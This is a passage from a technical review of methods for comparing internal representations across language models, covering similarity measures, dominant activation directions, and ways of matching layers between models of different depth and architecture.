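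The representations in Pythia, SmolLM2 and OLMo changed sharply, and in related ways, on entering the final layer. Gabriel and colleagues do not claim to know why. If they took the final-layer vectors after a closing normalisation step, that step could explain part of the change.

They also tested whether they could translate one model's vectors into another's. They translated each held-out text's vector and checked whether the nearest of 32 candidates in the other model was the same text, which would happen 3% of the time by chance. One method allowed any linear map, while the other, generalised Procrustes analysis, allowed only a rotation or reflection of each model's main dimensions towards a shared average.

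| Depth | Unrestricted linear maps | Rotations only |
|---|---|---|
| 25–75% | 0.56–0.67 | 0.26–0.40 |
| Final layer | 0.82 and 0.85 | 0.91 and 0.93 |

The middle layers therefore contain more matching information than the RSA scores indicate. A linear map can recover this information because it can stretch some directions and shrink others, which a rotation cannot do. At the final layer, the geometry is similar enough for a rotation to suffice, and restricting the map to a rotation helps by reducing overfitting.

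The researchers fitted each linear map, which had up to 2,048 × 2,048 weights (about four million), on only 128 texts, so the exact accuracies could change with more data. The advantage of linear maps in the middle layers is more convincing because the test used new texts. The models are also small, and Gabriel and colleagues wrote all the texts themselves. The second set of texts gave nearly the same profile, so a few odd sentences are unlikely to have caused it.

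### Broad agreement, and profiles that depend on the inputs

In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) compared every pair of layers between Qwen3-8B and NV-Embed-v2, a model trained to produce text embeddings, using 1,024 image captions from Wikipedia. Mutual k-NN with ten neighbours was around 0.5 across many pairs of early and middle layers, far above the chance level of about 0.01. The final layer never had the highest score and was sometimes far below it. When they compared Qwen3-8B with an image model, agreement appeared mainly in later layers and peaked at Qwen's layer 30 of 36. The layer at which a text model agrees most with another model therefore depends on the other model.

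Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, also found broad agreement when they compared the direction from one text to another instead of the position of each text. Between language models, this similarity was high across much of the grid, especially in the middle and deep layers.

Wu and Khosla provide the clearest sign that how agreement changes with depth depends on the inputs and the measure, because they varied both while using the same pool of models. On diverse sentences, agreement measured by RSA generally declined with depth, but agreement rose through the middle layers when they fitted a rotation or an unrestricted linear map instead. On a separate set of sentences written by people for a neuroscience experiment, agreement peaked in the middle of the network.

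| Study | Items compared | How vectors were obtained | Measure | Where models agreed most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | Matched SAE features | Feature directions | SVCCA and RSA | Middle |
| Acevedo and colleagues | English sentences from novels | Average of the last 20 tokens | Information imbalance | From after 10% to about 50% depth |
| Herbst and colleagues | Image captions | Average over tokens | Mutual k-NN | Early to middle |
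| Shang and colleagues | Image captions | Average over tokens, then whitening | Similarity of directions between texts | Broad, especially middle and deep |
| Gabriel and colleagues | Short texts in eight categories | Average over tokens | RSA | Final layer, apart from the embeddings |
| Wu and Khosla | Varied sentences | Average over tokens, without special tokens | RSA | Early |

The studies also differ in how closely related their models are. Lan and colleagues needed models with the same tokenizer to match features by token, and most of their pairs are of models from the same family. Son and colleagues' two Gemma models are also from one family. Such models may share training data and design decisions that make their middle layers alike. Gabriel and colleagues' five models share much less. Gabriel and colleagues also used different measures from the other two studies, so the results do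 not show how much of the difference in findings comes from the models.

### What the models agree about

Even where two models agree strongly, they may not agree about meaning. Wu and Khosla tested this by changing the sentences that one model received. They call the method counterfactual RSA. If g(xⱼ) is an altered version of sentence xⱼ, the score is

CF-RSA = Spearman correlation of D_A(xᵢ, xⱼ) with D_B(xᵢ, g(xⱼ)), over all i ≠ j

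Here D_A and D_B are the distances in models A and B. If the alteration changes something the models' agreement depends on, the score drops below the ordinary RSA score, so an unchanged score means the agreement did not depend on what was altered.

Swapping who did what to whom, as in "The president advised the doctor" and its reverse, made almost no difference to the score. Neither did rearranging clauses or reversing the order of two sentences. Changing the logical scope, as from "Nobody is riding the bicycle" to "A person is riding the bicycle", reduced the score from 0.43 to 0.18. These scores come from the next-to-last layer, but Wu and Khosla repeated the tests at other depths. The effect of logical scope was smallest in the first layer, grew through the middle of the network and shrank towards the output. The effect of swapping roles was negligible throughout.

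This weakens the usual argument for comparing models in their middle layers. If those layers are the right place to compare because they contain meaning composed from words and their arrangement, agreement there should fall when "the doctor" and "the president" swap roles. The models may well represent the difference, but it has little effect on the distances that RSA compares. The result for logical scope gives the argument more support, though changing "nobody" to "a person" also changes the words. Wu and Khosla argue that vocabulary cannot be the whole explanation because the effect grows with depth.

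Word order matters more when it is completely disrupted. In another test, one model received intact sentences and the other received altered ones. Paraphrasing reduced RSA only from 0.47 to 0.44, but scrambling the words reduced it to 0.22. In the first layer, scrambled sentences matched the originals better than paraphrases did. This reversed within the early layers, and the paraphrases' advantage grew through the middle layers. Middle layers are therefore better than early ones for comparing how models represent sentences and not just lists of words.

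However, two models' representations can agree somewhat even when the input has no meaning. When both models received the same lists of invented words, RSA was still 0.31, compared with 0.38 for lists of real words. This agreement must come from something other than meaning, perhaps spelling or how the words split into tokens. A mid-depth score of 0.3 on ordinary text would be hard to interpret without such a comparison.

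Agreement between models also depends on how the sentences are related. Wu and Khosla built groups of 50 sentences that shared one property and measured agreement within each group. Agreement was 0.50 within groups of paraphrases, slightly above the 0.48 for unrelated sentences. It was 0.33 within groups that shared only a grammatical form, which scored lowest at every depth. The disagreement they had found earlier about close neighbours therefore does not extend to every set of related sentences. When Wu and Khosla widened the neighbourhoods to 20% of the texts, agreement within them rose to 0.31.

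### Attention sinks and compression

The conflicting profiles may partly come from a few extremely large values in the middle layers, called massive activations. These occur mostly on the first token. Many attention heads also direct most of their attention to that token, even when it carries little information, a pattern known as an attention sink.

In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) connected attention sinks to the mid-depth drop in prompt entropy that Skean and colleagues had found. In six models, the length of the first token's vector rose by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 in the early layers. Prompt entropy fell and the sinks appeared at about the same depth. In Pythia-410M, the change came at layer 5 whatever the input.

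They also proved that a sufficiently long vector must lower the entropy. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector and R the total squared length of all the others, with c = M/R. Let α, between 0 and 1, measure how closely the other vectors line up with the first. The share of the total squared length that lies along the strongest direction is then

p₁ ≥ (c + α) / (c + 1)

Suppose a text has 20 tokens, and the first token's vector has length 100 while the other 19 have length 1. The first vector's squared length, M, is 10,000, the other squared lengths add up to R = 19, and the ratio c = M/R is about 526. Even if α is 0, meaning every other vector is at right angles to the first, at least 99.8% of the vectors' total squared length lies along one direction.

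In the models that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured, the alignment of the other vectors contributed little, so the mid-depth drop in entropy mostly reflects the length of one vector. Their intervention on Llama 3 8B supports this. When they removed what the first layer's MLP adds to the first token, entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02, and the attention sinks disappeared.

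One theory interprets the middle layers, from about 20% to 85% depth, as a phase of compressed computation between an early phase that mixes information across tokens and a late phase that refines the output. Whether or not this theory is correct, an anchor at 50% depth is well inside the range where massive activations are present.

A long first-token vector can also distort comparisons between different texts, because pooling includes it in each text's average. Suppose the first token's vector has length 1,000 and is the same in every text, while the other vectors have lengths of about 1. The first token then contributes a vector of length 100 to the average of a 10-token text and one of length 50 to the average of a 20-token text. The two averages are about 50 apart just because the texts differ in length, and the other tokens can change that distance by at most 2.

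In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) found that averaging all the tokens gave a cosine similarity of almost exactly 1 for practically any two words, including random pairs, until he left out the first position. Gabriel and colleagues averaged all tokens, while Acevedo and colleagues averaged the last 20 tokens of sentences with at least 40, which excludes the first. This difference could help explain why Gabriel and colleagues found the least agreement in the middle layers and Acevedo and colleagues found a great deal. It is unlikely to be the only reason, since Herbst and colleagues also averaged tokens and found high agreement in early and middle layers. Gabriel and colleagues also found only weak correlations between distances and text length, at most 0.18, in a check they report with their final-layer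 results.

### When one direction dominates a comparison

Leaving out the first token does not always solve the problem. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much of the variance in a middle layer lies along its first principal component, the direction along which the vectors vary most. The share was 70% in Gemma-2-9B, 78% in Gemma-2-2B, 97% in Llama-3.1-8B and 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Excluding the first position reduced it to 3% in Llama but only to 99.7% in Qwen. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that one or two components are enough to explain 50% to 90% of the variance in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, while Llama-3-8B requires hundreds. Gabriel and colleagues found that two components held 98% to 99.8% of the variance in the middle layers of their four transformers, but only 10% to 20% in Mamba. Mamba's agreement with the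 transformers came closest to their agreement with one another at 75% depth.

The effect on CKA follows from its formula. If nearly all the variance lies along one direction in each model, each text has in effect a single coordinate, sᵢ in the first model and tᵢ in the second. After centring, K(i, j) is approximately sᵢsⱼ and L(i, j) is approximately tᵢtⱼ, so

CKA ≈ (Σ sᵢtᵢ)² / (Σ sᵢ² × Σ tᵢ²)

This is the squared correlation between two lists of numbers. CKA will be close to 1 if both lists mostly reflect text length, and close to 0 if they reflect unrelated quirks. Either way, it doesn't depend much on the remaining thousands of dimensions. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) found something similar within Llama 2 chat models, where the top three components largely determined CKA between neighbouring layers.

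The R² of a linear map has the same weakness. If one direction accounts for 97% of the variance, a map that predicts only that direction scores 0.97. Delisle and Tan report an equivalent problem with SAEs. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the main direction unexplained.

Cárdenas Piepereit shows how much similarity measures can differ at the same layers. He compared Qwen2-0.5B with FLAN-T5-base, which has a bidirectional encoder, at 25% to 75% depth, and repeated the comparison with untrained versions of both.

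| Models | Mutual k-NN | CKA | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.05–0.06 | 0.81–0.82 | 0.95 |
| Trained | 0.18–0.30 | 0.013–0.015 | 0.11–0.12 |

Training made the models much less alike as measured by CKA and Procrustes, but more alike as measured by mutual k-NN. He attributes the reversal to a few dimensions with very large values in the trained models. Another possible cause of the high CKA between untrained models is that the test used only 24 pairs of concepts. With few inputs and many dimensions, the inputs' vectors can be nearly at right angles to each other in both models. Each model's table of inner products between inputs is then large on the diagonal and close to zero elsewhere, which gives a high CKA even if the models share nothing specific.

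Mutual k-NN seems more reliable here because, among texts with similar positions along a dominant direction, the other dimensions determine which are nearest. But it uses the same distances to find neighbours, so the dominant direction can still determine which texts count as close.

Dominant directions also affect SAE comparisons, even between two SAEs trained on the same model. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting point. Two such SAEs shared roughly half their features overall, but in GPT-2 an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in the other SAE. An SAE can rebuild the dominant direction from many combinations of features, and each training run finds a different one. A researcher who compared the most important features of two models could therefore mistake this instability for a difference between the models.

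The two Gemma 2 models were exceptions, with 87% and 92% of their top 50 features recurring. They also had the least dominant main directions of the ten models tested. Much of the evidence that SAE features overlap most in the middle comes from the Gemma 2 models, so the pattern may not be as clear in Qwen or Llama. Lan and colleagues compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1, but only at layer 25 of 32.

### Rescaling the directions before comparing

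If a few dominant directions hide agreement in the middle layers, weighting all directions equally should reveal it. Gabriel and colleagues' unrestricted linear maps do this implicitly because they can shrink the dominant directions. Shang and colleagues do it explicitly with whitening, which divides each principal component by its standard deviation so that all have the same variance. They then fit a single rotation between two models and test it on other texts.

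Let aᵢ and bᵢ be the vectors for text i in the two models after this step. Shang and colleagues compare

pointwise similarity = cos(aᵢ, bᵢ)

displacement similarity = cos(aᵢ − aⱼ, bᵢ − bⱼ)

Displacement similarity measures whether moving from text i to text j means moving in the same direction in both models. Across pairs of language models, displacement similarity averaged 0.73 on captions and pointwise similarity averaged 0.36. For concepts such as "dog" and "cat", each represented by an average over many examples, the scores were 0.91 and 0.36. Displacement similarity was near zero between untrained models, so the similarity between trained models does not come from the architecture alone.

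The gap between pointwise and displacement similarity is less informative than it looks. Shang and colleagues add each model's average vector back before calculating pointwise similarity. If two models arrange their texts identically but have averages that point in different directions, pointwise similarity falls while displacement similarity stays at 1, because subtracting one text's vector from another's cancels the average. CKA also removes the average, so a low pointwise score does not imply a low CKA. Shang and colleagues did not calculate CKA or mutual k-NN on the same vectors, which would have shown how much displacement similarity adds to those measures.

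Their results still suggest that rotations can work in the middle layers if whitening first gives the directions equal weight. Gabriel and colleagues' rotations, which did not include whitening, recovered the right text at most 40% of the time in those layers. The two studies also used different models, texts and scores, so whitening may not explain the whole difference. Repeating Gabriel and colleagues' test with whitened vectors would show how much it explains.

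Whitening also amplifies directions that contain mostly noise. Dropping the weakest directions before whitening reduces this problem. Herbst and colleagues found that neighbour agreement between language and image models stayed the same or improved slightly for most models when they kept only enough principal components to explain 40% of the variance. About 100 dimensions captured most of the agreement, although the original text vectors had between 1,536 and 5,120. When they kept far fewer than 100, the agreement fell sharply.

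## Matching depths between models with different numbers of layers

Layer 16 is the last layer of Llama-3.2-1B but only a fifth of the way through Llama-3.1-70B, so most researchers match layers by relative depth instead of by number. This method assumes that a model with more layers spreads the same stages of processing evenly over them. Several studies have tested that assumption.

### Three ways of counting layers

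Suppose model A has L_A layers and model B has L_B. Relative depth pairs layer *l* of A with layer

m = ⌊ l × L_B / L_A ⌋

of B, where the brackets mean rounding down. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, note that most earlier methods for translating one model's vectors into another's pair layers in roughly this way. They also describe terminal alignment, which counts backwards from the output and so pairs the last layer with the last and the next-to-last with the next-to-last. For Llama-3.1-8B, with 32 layers, and Gemma-2-9B, with 42, the rules give different answers:

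| Llama layer | Gemma layer with the same number | Gemma layer at the same relative depth | Gemma layer counted from the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 13 | 20 |
| 16 | 16 | 21 | 26 |
| 30 | 30 | 39 | 40 |

Percentages also depend on how a paper numbers a model's layers. The fourth of Pythia-70M's six layers is at 67% depth if numbering starts at one. If numbering starts at zero, it is layer 3, and its depth is 50% if that number is divided by the number of layers or 60% if it is divided by the highest layer number. In an 80-layer model, the percentages from these conventions differ by only about one point.

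The ice-climbing example from Wolfram and Schein fits matching layers by counting from the end better than matching them by relative depth. Llama's layer 10 and Gemma's layer 20, which shared seven of ten neighbours, are at 31% and 48% depth, but both have 22 layers after them. The other pair, layers 30 and 40, is at 94% and 95% depth. It fits both methods, so it rules out only matching by layer number.

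One text is not enough to show which layers match best. Gemma's layer 13 might share as many neighbours with Llama's layer 10 as Gemma's layer 20 does, but the example does not include layer 13.

### The diagonal in 24 models

Wolfram and Schein's main experiment covers 24 models from five developers, with 1 to 70 billion parameters and 16 to 80 layers. They ran the 2,048 web texts, mostly news articles, through every model. For each pair of models, they used mutual k-NN with k = 10 to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other.

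The highest scores in these grids run diagonally, from the models' first layers to their last. This pattern requires a text's neighbours to change from layer to layer within each model, or the scores would be high everywhere. The neighbours must also change in a similar order in both models, or there would be no diagonal. The pattern appeared for every tested value of k, even k = 1.

To test it statistically, Wolfram and Schein had to define the diagonal of a grid that is not square. If the deeper model has n layers and the shallower one has m, layer i of the deeper model and layer j of the shallower one are on the generalised diagonal when

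j ≤ i ≤ j + n − m

For Gemma and Llama, n − m is 10, so Llama's layer 16 corresponds to Gemma's layers 16 to 26, or 38% to 62% depth. Layer 16 is the match when counting from the first layer, and layer 26 is the match when counting back from the last. Layer 21, in the centre of the range, is the match by relative depth.

In every pair of models, the average score was higher on this diagonal than off it. An ordinary t-test gave a p-value of at most 8 × 10⁻⁷ for every pair, but that test assumes the grid's cells are independent, and neighbouring cells resemble each other. Wolfram and Schein therefore used a block bootstrap as well. They cut each grid into overlapping blocks of five by five cells and drew blocks at random to build 100,000 new grids. This preserves the resemblance between neighbouring cells but scrambles the large-scale pattern. The p-value is the share of new grids in which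 the diagonal stands out at least as much as in the real one. The highest p-value for any pair was 0.005, or 0.015 with blocks of ten by ten, which supports the claim that every pair has a diagonal.

A significant result gives less information about exactly where a layer's match lies, especially when the models differ greatly in depth. For Llama-3.1-70B, with 80 layers, and Mistral-7B, with 32, the generalised diagonal covers 61% of the grid. It counts any Llama layer from 16 to 64 (20% to 80% depth) as corresponding to Mistral's layer 16. For such a pair, a significant result mainly rules out a resemblance between early layers of one model and late layers of the other.

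In a second, more specific analysis, Wolfram and Schein took each layer of one model and found the most similar layer of the other. These best matches stayed close to proportional depth in every pair.

The score of the best match between models was also about the same at every depth, so on web text this measure gives no reason to prefer middle layers. An earlier study of older models found more agreement in early layers.

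However, the diagonal depends on the input texts. It disappeared when the inputs were random strings of 100 letters, digits and punctuation marks. Early and late layers of different models all resembled one another, because they grouped strings by their last few characters, while middle layers differed. When one model processed English book passages and the other processed German translations, a weak diagonal remained, and similarity was highest in the middle. Relative depth is therefore a reasonable way to match layers on ordinary text, but researchers using unusual inputs should check that the diagonal is still there.

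### Uneven compression

The grid for Llama-3.1-70B and Mistral-7B also shows that the larger model's extra layers are not spread evenly through its depth. The early layers correspond almost one to one, while many middle layers of Llama correspond to only a few in Mistral. The late layers are all fairly similar to one another, so none has a distinct match. Wolfram and Schein suggest that models of any size need about the same number of layers to parse their input, and that larger models use their extra layers for more abstract work that smaller models compress or omit.

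They write that the first 15 to 20 layers of different models generally correspond one to one. If this held for Mistral and Llama, Mistral's layer 15, at 47% depth, would match Llama's layer 15, at 19%. That is hard to reconcile with their finding that the best matches stay close to proportional depth, so the one-to-one correspondence may end at an earlier layer in this pair.

Even a short stretch would upset a midpoint rule. Suppose that the first ten layers match one to one and that Mistral's other 22 layers are spread evenly over Llama's other 70. Mistral's midpoint, layer 16, then matches layer

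10 + 6 × 70/22 ≈ 29

of Llama, at 36% depth. Llama's own midpoint, layer 40, matches layer 19 of Mistral, at 59%. A researcher who compared the two midpoints would be reading Llama 11 layers too late, and the models would probably look less alike than they are.

*Contravariance Theory* calls this kind of shift "depth warping" and defines it for individual features, so the features in one layer of a network can correspond to features spread across several nearby layers of another.

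Similar layers can sit at different depths even when two models have the same number of layers. *Lngram* (2026) compares a language model with a version that has an added memory component. For each layer of the modified model, the researchers averaged the numbers of the most similar layers in the original, as measured by CKA, giving more weight to the more similar ones. In the middle of the model, this average was often two or three layers higher than the modified layer's own number. The memory component seems to let the model reach a given stage of processing in an earlier layer, and matching layers by number or percentage of depth would not show this.

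### Predicting a deep model from a shallow one

A deeper model could use its extra layers for new kinds of computation or for doing the same work in smaller steps. Relative depth makes more sense in the second case, because each stage then has a counterpart in the shallower model. Csordás and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 28 layers, and Qwen2.5-14B, which has 48. They trained a linear map F from every layer of the smaller model to every layer of the larger one, 1,344 maps in all, and measured the relative error

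error(m, l) = ‖x_large(l) − F(x_small(m))‖ / ‖x_large(l)‖

where x_small(m) and x_large(l) are the two models' vectors after layers m and l.

The prediction errors formed a clear diagonal: layers of the larger model were best predicted from layers at the same relative depth in the smaller one, although some ranges of layers were easier to predict than others. If the larger model performed new computation, some of its layers should have been hard to predict from any layer of the smaller one. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the larger model is more likely a "stretched out" version of the smaller one.

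The evidence for matching layers by relative depth is stronger here than the evidence against new computation. If one direction dominates the middle layers of these models, as it does in Qwen2.5-7B, a map could have a low error just by predicting that direction well, and still miss new computation in other directions. The models also come from one developer, so their layers are probably easier to match than those of unrelated models.

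*A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) found a similar result in a more controlled experiment, which trained transformers of different depths on the same synthetic data and compared them with a theoretical network that does the required computation in seven steps. The similarity between layers followed the same pattern at every depth, stretched over the available layers. Below a minimum depth, a model can't fit in all the steps and its predictions are worse. Predicting ordinary text has no such fixed list of steps, so the experiment shows that models can spread a computation evenly over their layers, but not that large language models always do.

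### Letting the scores choose the match

Instead of assuming a rule, a researcher can pair each layer with whichever layer of the other model scores highest:

best match of layer l = the layer m with the highest similarity S(l, m)

Pairing each layer with its highest-scoring layer in the other model can find a counterpart at a different relative depth, but the pairs can depend on which model the matching starts from. Suppose layers 5 and 6 of model A both score highest with layer 8 of model B, at 0.6 and 0.7. Starting from A, both layers are paired with layer 8. Starting from B, layer 8 is paired with layer 6, and layer 5 may have no partner. Where several neighbouring layers score almost the same, noise determines which scores highest.

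Shah and Khosla (2025), in *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport*, avoid this by matching all layers at once. Their method gives every pair of layers a cost C(l, m), which is lower the more alike the layers are, and finds the weights P(l, m) that minimise the total

Σ P(l, m) C(l, m)

subject to the condition that every layer of A carries the same total weight, 1/L_A, and every layer of B carries 1/L_B. A layer can split its weight among several layers of the other model, but no layer can go unused.

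They applied this to Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, using 2,552 sentences and averaging the token vectors. Early layers matched early layers and late layers matched late ones, and one layer of a shallower model often matched several consecutive layers of a deeper one. Choosing the best match for each layer separately gave much noisier results, even with RSA or linear prediction as the measure. This conflicts with the clear diagonal that Csordás and colleagues found with linear maps, though the two studies used different texts and summarized the tokens differently.

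The equal-weight condition partly determines the result. The order of the matches is a real finding, because the condition does not force early layers to match early ones. But once the layers are in order, equal weights allow only one arrangement, proportional depth. The method could not represent a stretch of one-to-one matches followed by heavy compression, as in Llama-3.1-70B and Mistral-7B.

The choice of layers also made little difference to how well one model's vectors could reconstruct the other's. Across six pairs of models, the correlation between reconstructed and real values was 0.38 to 0.56 with the optimal weights and 0.37 to 0.51 when Shah and Khosla reassigned the layers at random. Random assignment did better than matching each layer separately to its best counterpart in four of the six pairs, perhaps because it still blends several layers.

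Sudakov and colleagues learn the match from data instead. For each layer of a target model, a small network assigns weights to all the layers of a source model, mixes their vectors, and translates the mixture into the target's space. They trained it on about a thousand conversations for each of 42 ordered pairs of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, and tested it on 300 other prompts. They mainly measured how often the real vector closest to a translated one came from the same prompt.

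The learned weights achieved this 81% to 85% of the time, depending on whether the source model was smaller than, similar to or larger than the target. With the same training but layers fixed by relative depth, the figure was 69% to 76%. Where it applied, counting from the end did about as well as relative depth on this test. On the reverse test, which starts from the real vector, it did somewhat worse when the source model was larger. Weighting layers by their CKA scores reached only 54% to 63%. If a researcher can choose only one layer for each layer of the other model, it is hard to do better than relative depth, and using a similarity measure may well give worse matches.

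The learned weights mostly matched layers in order of depth, but they matched each target layer to a band of source layers. When the models differed in depth, this band curved away from the straight diagonal around the middle of the network, where Wolfram and Schein also saw uneven compression. The curve was less clear for Gemma. The learned weights improved most on matching by relative depth when the models came from different families.

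Some of that advantage may come from a mixture of several layers containing more information than any single layer, rather than from better matching. The weights also varied with the input, and versions of the method with fixed weights did worse, so there may be no single layer in another model that is the right match for every text.

### Landmarks within each model

Another approach is to choose a layer from each model separately using the same criterion, such as where some property is easiest to read, and compare the models at those layers. Because the layers are chosen without comparing the models' vectors, the choice cannot directly inflate the similarity score.

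One way to match depths is to use the layer where a probe is most accurate, but that layer is unstable when accuracy barely changes with depth. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, therefore also calculate a centre of mass, much as Tikhomirova and Wulff do, but weight each layer by the probe's full accuracy. It ranges from 0 for the first layer to 1 for the last. They trained probes to recognise whether two words are synonyms, opposites, or a general and a more specific term, in Pythia-70M (6 layers), GPT-2 (12) and Llama-3.1-8B (32). The centre of mass was close to 0.5 for every relation in every model, while the most accurate layer varied without a consistent order and had wide margins of error.

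Similar accuracy at every layer would give the same result, so it doesn't necessarily support the midpoint. Suppose accuracy in a six-layer model rises steadily from 0.43 in the first layer to 0.49 in the last, which gives about the same average and peak as Diera and Scherp report for synonyms in Pythia-70M. The centre would be 0.52, even though the last layer is the best. Subtracting the lowest accuracy from every layer first, as Tikhomirova and Wulff do, moves the centre to 0.73. Without that step, matching models by their centres is almost the same as matching them at 50% depth.

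The depth at which a model's prediction begins to settle is a landmark based on what its layers do. In their study of effective depth (how many layers do work that later computation depends on), Hu and colleagues used the layer where additions start reinforcing the residual stream, along with two landmarks based on the prediction. The first of these two is the layer where the KL divergence between the logit lens's prediction and the final one falls below half its maximum. The second is the layer where the lens's five most likely tokens first overlap with the final five by more than 0.3. The results below are for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K.

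| Model | Layers | Additions start reinforcing | Difference halves | Top five overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 28 | 75% | 82% | 86% |
| 7 billion | 28 | 75% | 93% | 96% |
| 14 billion | 48 | 69% | 88% | 96% |
| 32 billion | 64 | 73% | 92% | 95% |

The layer where additions start reinforcing the residual stream moves from the 21st in the smallest model to the 47th in the largest, but it stays at roughly the same percentage of total depth. This supports matching layers by relative depth within one family of models. The logit-lens landmarks vary more, differing by three layers between the two models that have 28 layers each.

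In the 14-billion-parameter model, the first and last landmarks are 13 layers apart, so two researchers who both matched models by "where predictions settle" could end up comparing quite different layers. Some values are clearly unreliable. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for long reasoning, the halving point was at 7% depth on GSM8K but at 75% and 89% on two other question sets. The point where predictions begin to settle is different again, and Csordás and colleagues place it near the middle of Llama 3.1 70B, about where each layer's contribution drops.

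Curth and colleagues found that this depth can also vary with the difficulty of the problem. Anyone using it as a landmark should therefore measure it on the same inputs in both models, preferably the inputs used for the comparison.

### Concept allocation zones

Landmarks could also come from individual concepts. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, measures how well each layer separates texts that express a concept, such as credibility or negation, from texts that do not:

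S(l) = ‖a(l) − b(l)‖ / √( ½ (V_a(l) + V_b(l)) )

Here a(l) and b(l) are the average vectors of the two groups at layer l, and V_a(l) and V_b(l) are the total variances within them. Henry divides each model into zones, each containing one peak of this curve, and proposes that the model assembles the concept in these zones. If two models build a concept in the same stages, matching their peaks would align their layers more precisely than matching by percentage depth.

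Across 35 models and seven concepts, a concept had 2.2 zones per model on average, so there is often no single peak to match. In the 48-layer GPT-2-XL, credibility peaks at layer 9 and more strongly at layer 45 (19% and 94% depth). Henry predicted that in such cases one model's shallow peak would align with another's shallow peak, and its deep peak with the other's deep peak. The first version of the paper, in May 2026, reported that all 563 trials supported this prediction. The second version, in August, withdrew that verdict and left testing the prediction to later work, because a proper test needs a dedicated alignment method and suitable controls.

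A related prediction, that concepts peak in the same relative order in different models, failed in the second version. The median rank correlation between a model's order and the average order was 0.05, and 12 of the 29 models had a negative correlation. Those results used each concept's highest-scoring zone, where the score depends on height, width and other properties. When Henry used the tallest peak instead, the median rose to 0.43. A researcher matching models by concept would have to decide which peak to use before knowing whether the peaks correspond.

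## When the models differ in architecture or training

Two models can go through the same stages at different depths, particularly when they differ in architecture or training as well as in size. If a researcher compares them at the same percentage of their depth, this shift can look like a difference in what the models represent. It can also hide a real difference.

### How a shared anchor can mislead

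Suppose a researcher trains a probe for the same property at every layer of models A and B. In both models, its accuracy peaks at 80% and drops by one point for each percentage point of depth away from the peak. A peaks at 45% depth and B at 65%, so their accuracies at depth d are

A(d) = 80 − |d − 45|

B(d) = 80 − |d − 65|

| Anchor | Accuracy in A | Accuracy in B | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
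| 40% | 75 | 55 | A is better by 20 points |
| 50% | 75 | 65 | A is better by 10 points |
| 55% | 70 | 70 | No difference |
| 60% | 65 | 75 | B is better by 10 points |
| 70% | 55 | 75 | B is better by 20 points |

The curves differ only in position, but the researcher could conclude that A represents the property better, that B does, or that they are equal, depending entirely on the anchor.

Now suppose B does represent the property better, and peaks at 90% accuracy instead of 80%. At 50% depth, B scores 90 − 15 = 75, the same as A. The usual comparison at 50% depth would therefore miss the ten-point difference between their peaks.

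Similarity scores between middle layers can be misleading when two models form similar representations at different depths. If model B goes through the same sequence of representations as model A but 20 percentage points later, B's vectors at 50% depth correspond to A's at 30%. Comparing the two models at 50% depth then measures how much A's representations change between 30% and 50% depth.

Shifts of this size occur in real models. In *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures*, Hoang, Do and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models a list of 35 key–value pairs and asked for the value of one key. They then trained linear probes to predict the correct pair's position in the list from the last token's vector. The probe was most accurate at layer 10 of 24 in Pythia-1.4B (42% depth) and at layer 41 of 64 in Mamba-2.8B (64%), although both models learned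 from the same collection of text and use the same tokenizer. The two models' representations also differ in content, since the probe's best accuracy was 99.3% in Pythia and only 70.7% in Mamba.

The depth at which accuracy peaks can differ just as much between models with the same basic architecture. On a second task, in which the probe had to find the document that contained an answer, accuracy peaked at 47% depth in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and at 86% in Qwen2.5-32B. The Qwen figure is less informative because accuracy fell only five points from the peak to the final layer, compared with 24 points in Llama.

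Across both tasks, 35 of the 42 peaks fell between one third and two thirds of the way through the model, so the middle is a reasonable first guess for where to find this kind of information. But that range is 33 percentage points wide, so two models' peaks could both fall within it and still be further apart than the 20-point shift in the example above.

### Transformers and state-space models

Most language models are transformers, which use attention. State-space models such as Mamba instead compress the earlier text into a summary of fixed size. Both add each layer's output to a residual stream, so researchers can compare them the same way they compare two transformers.

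Gabriel and colleagues compared five models and found that two components dominated the middle layers in all of them except Mamba-1.4B. Mamba's two main components explained 56% of the variance only at the final layer.

The researchers also checked how often two models gave a text the same nearest neighbour, which is mutual k-NN with k = 1. At 75% depth, pairs of transformers agreed more often than pairs that included Mamba by only 0.014 on one set of texts and 0.004 on the other. At the final layer, the gaps were 0.16 and 0.17. A researcher who compared the models at 75% depth would conclude that Mamba's architecture makes almost no difference to which texts are neighbours, while one who used the final layer would find that all four Mamba pairs agreed less often than any of the six transformer pairs.

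Much of this late gap seems to come from three transformers, Pythia, SmolLM2 and OLMo, whose representations changed in related ways on entering the last layer. Mamba's representations changed much less there, and in a different direction. But those of Qwen2.5, also a transformer, changed even less than Mamba's, so a late reorganisation does not distinguish transformers from Mamba.

The small gap at 75% depth also calls for caution, because transformers agreed less with one another in the middle layers than at the end, so Mamba was compared against a lower baseline. Averaging the token vectors may also have disadvantaged Mamba throughout, because its last-token vector separated the text categories better than its average did.

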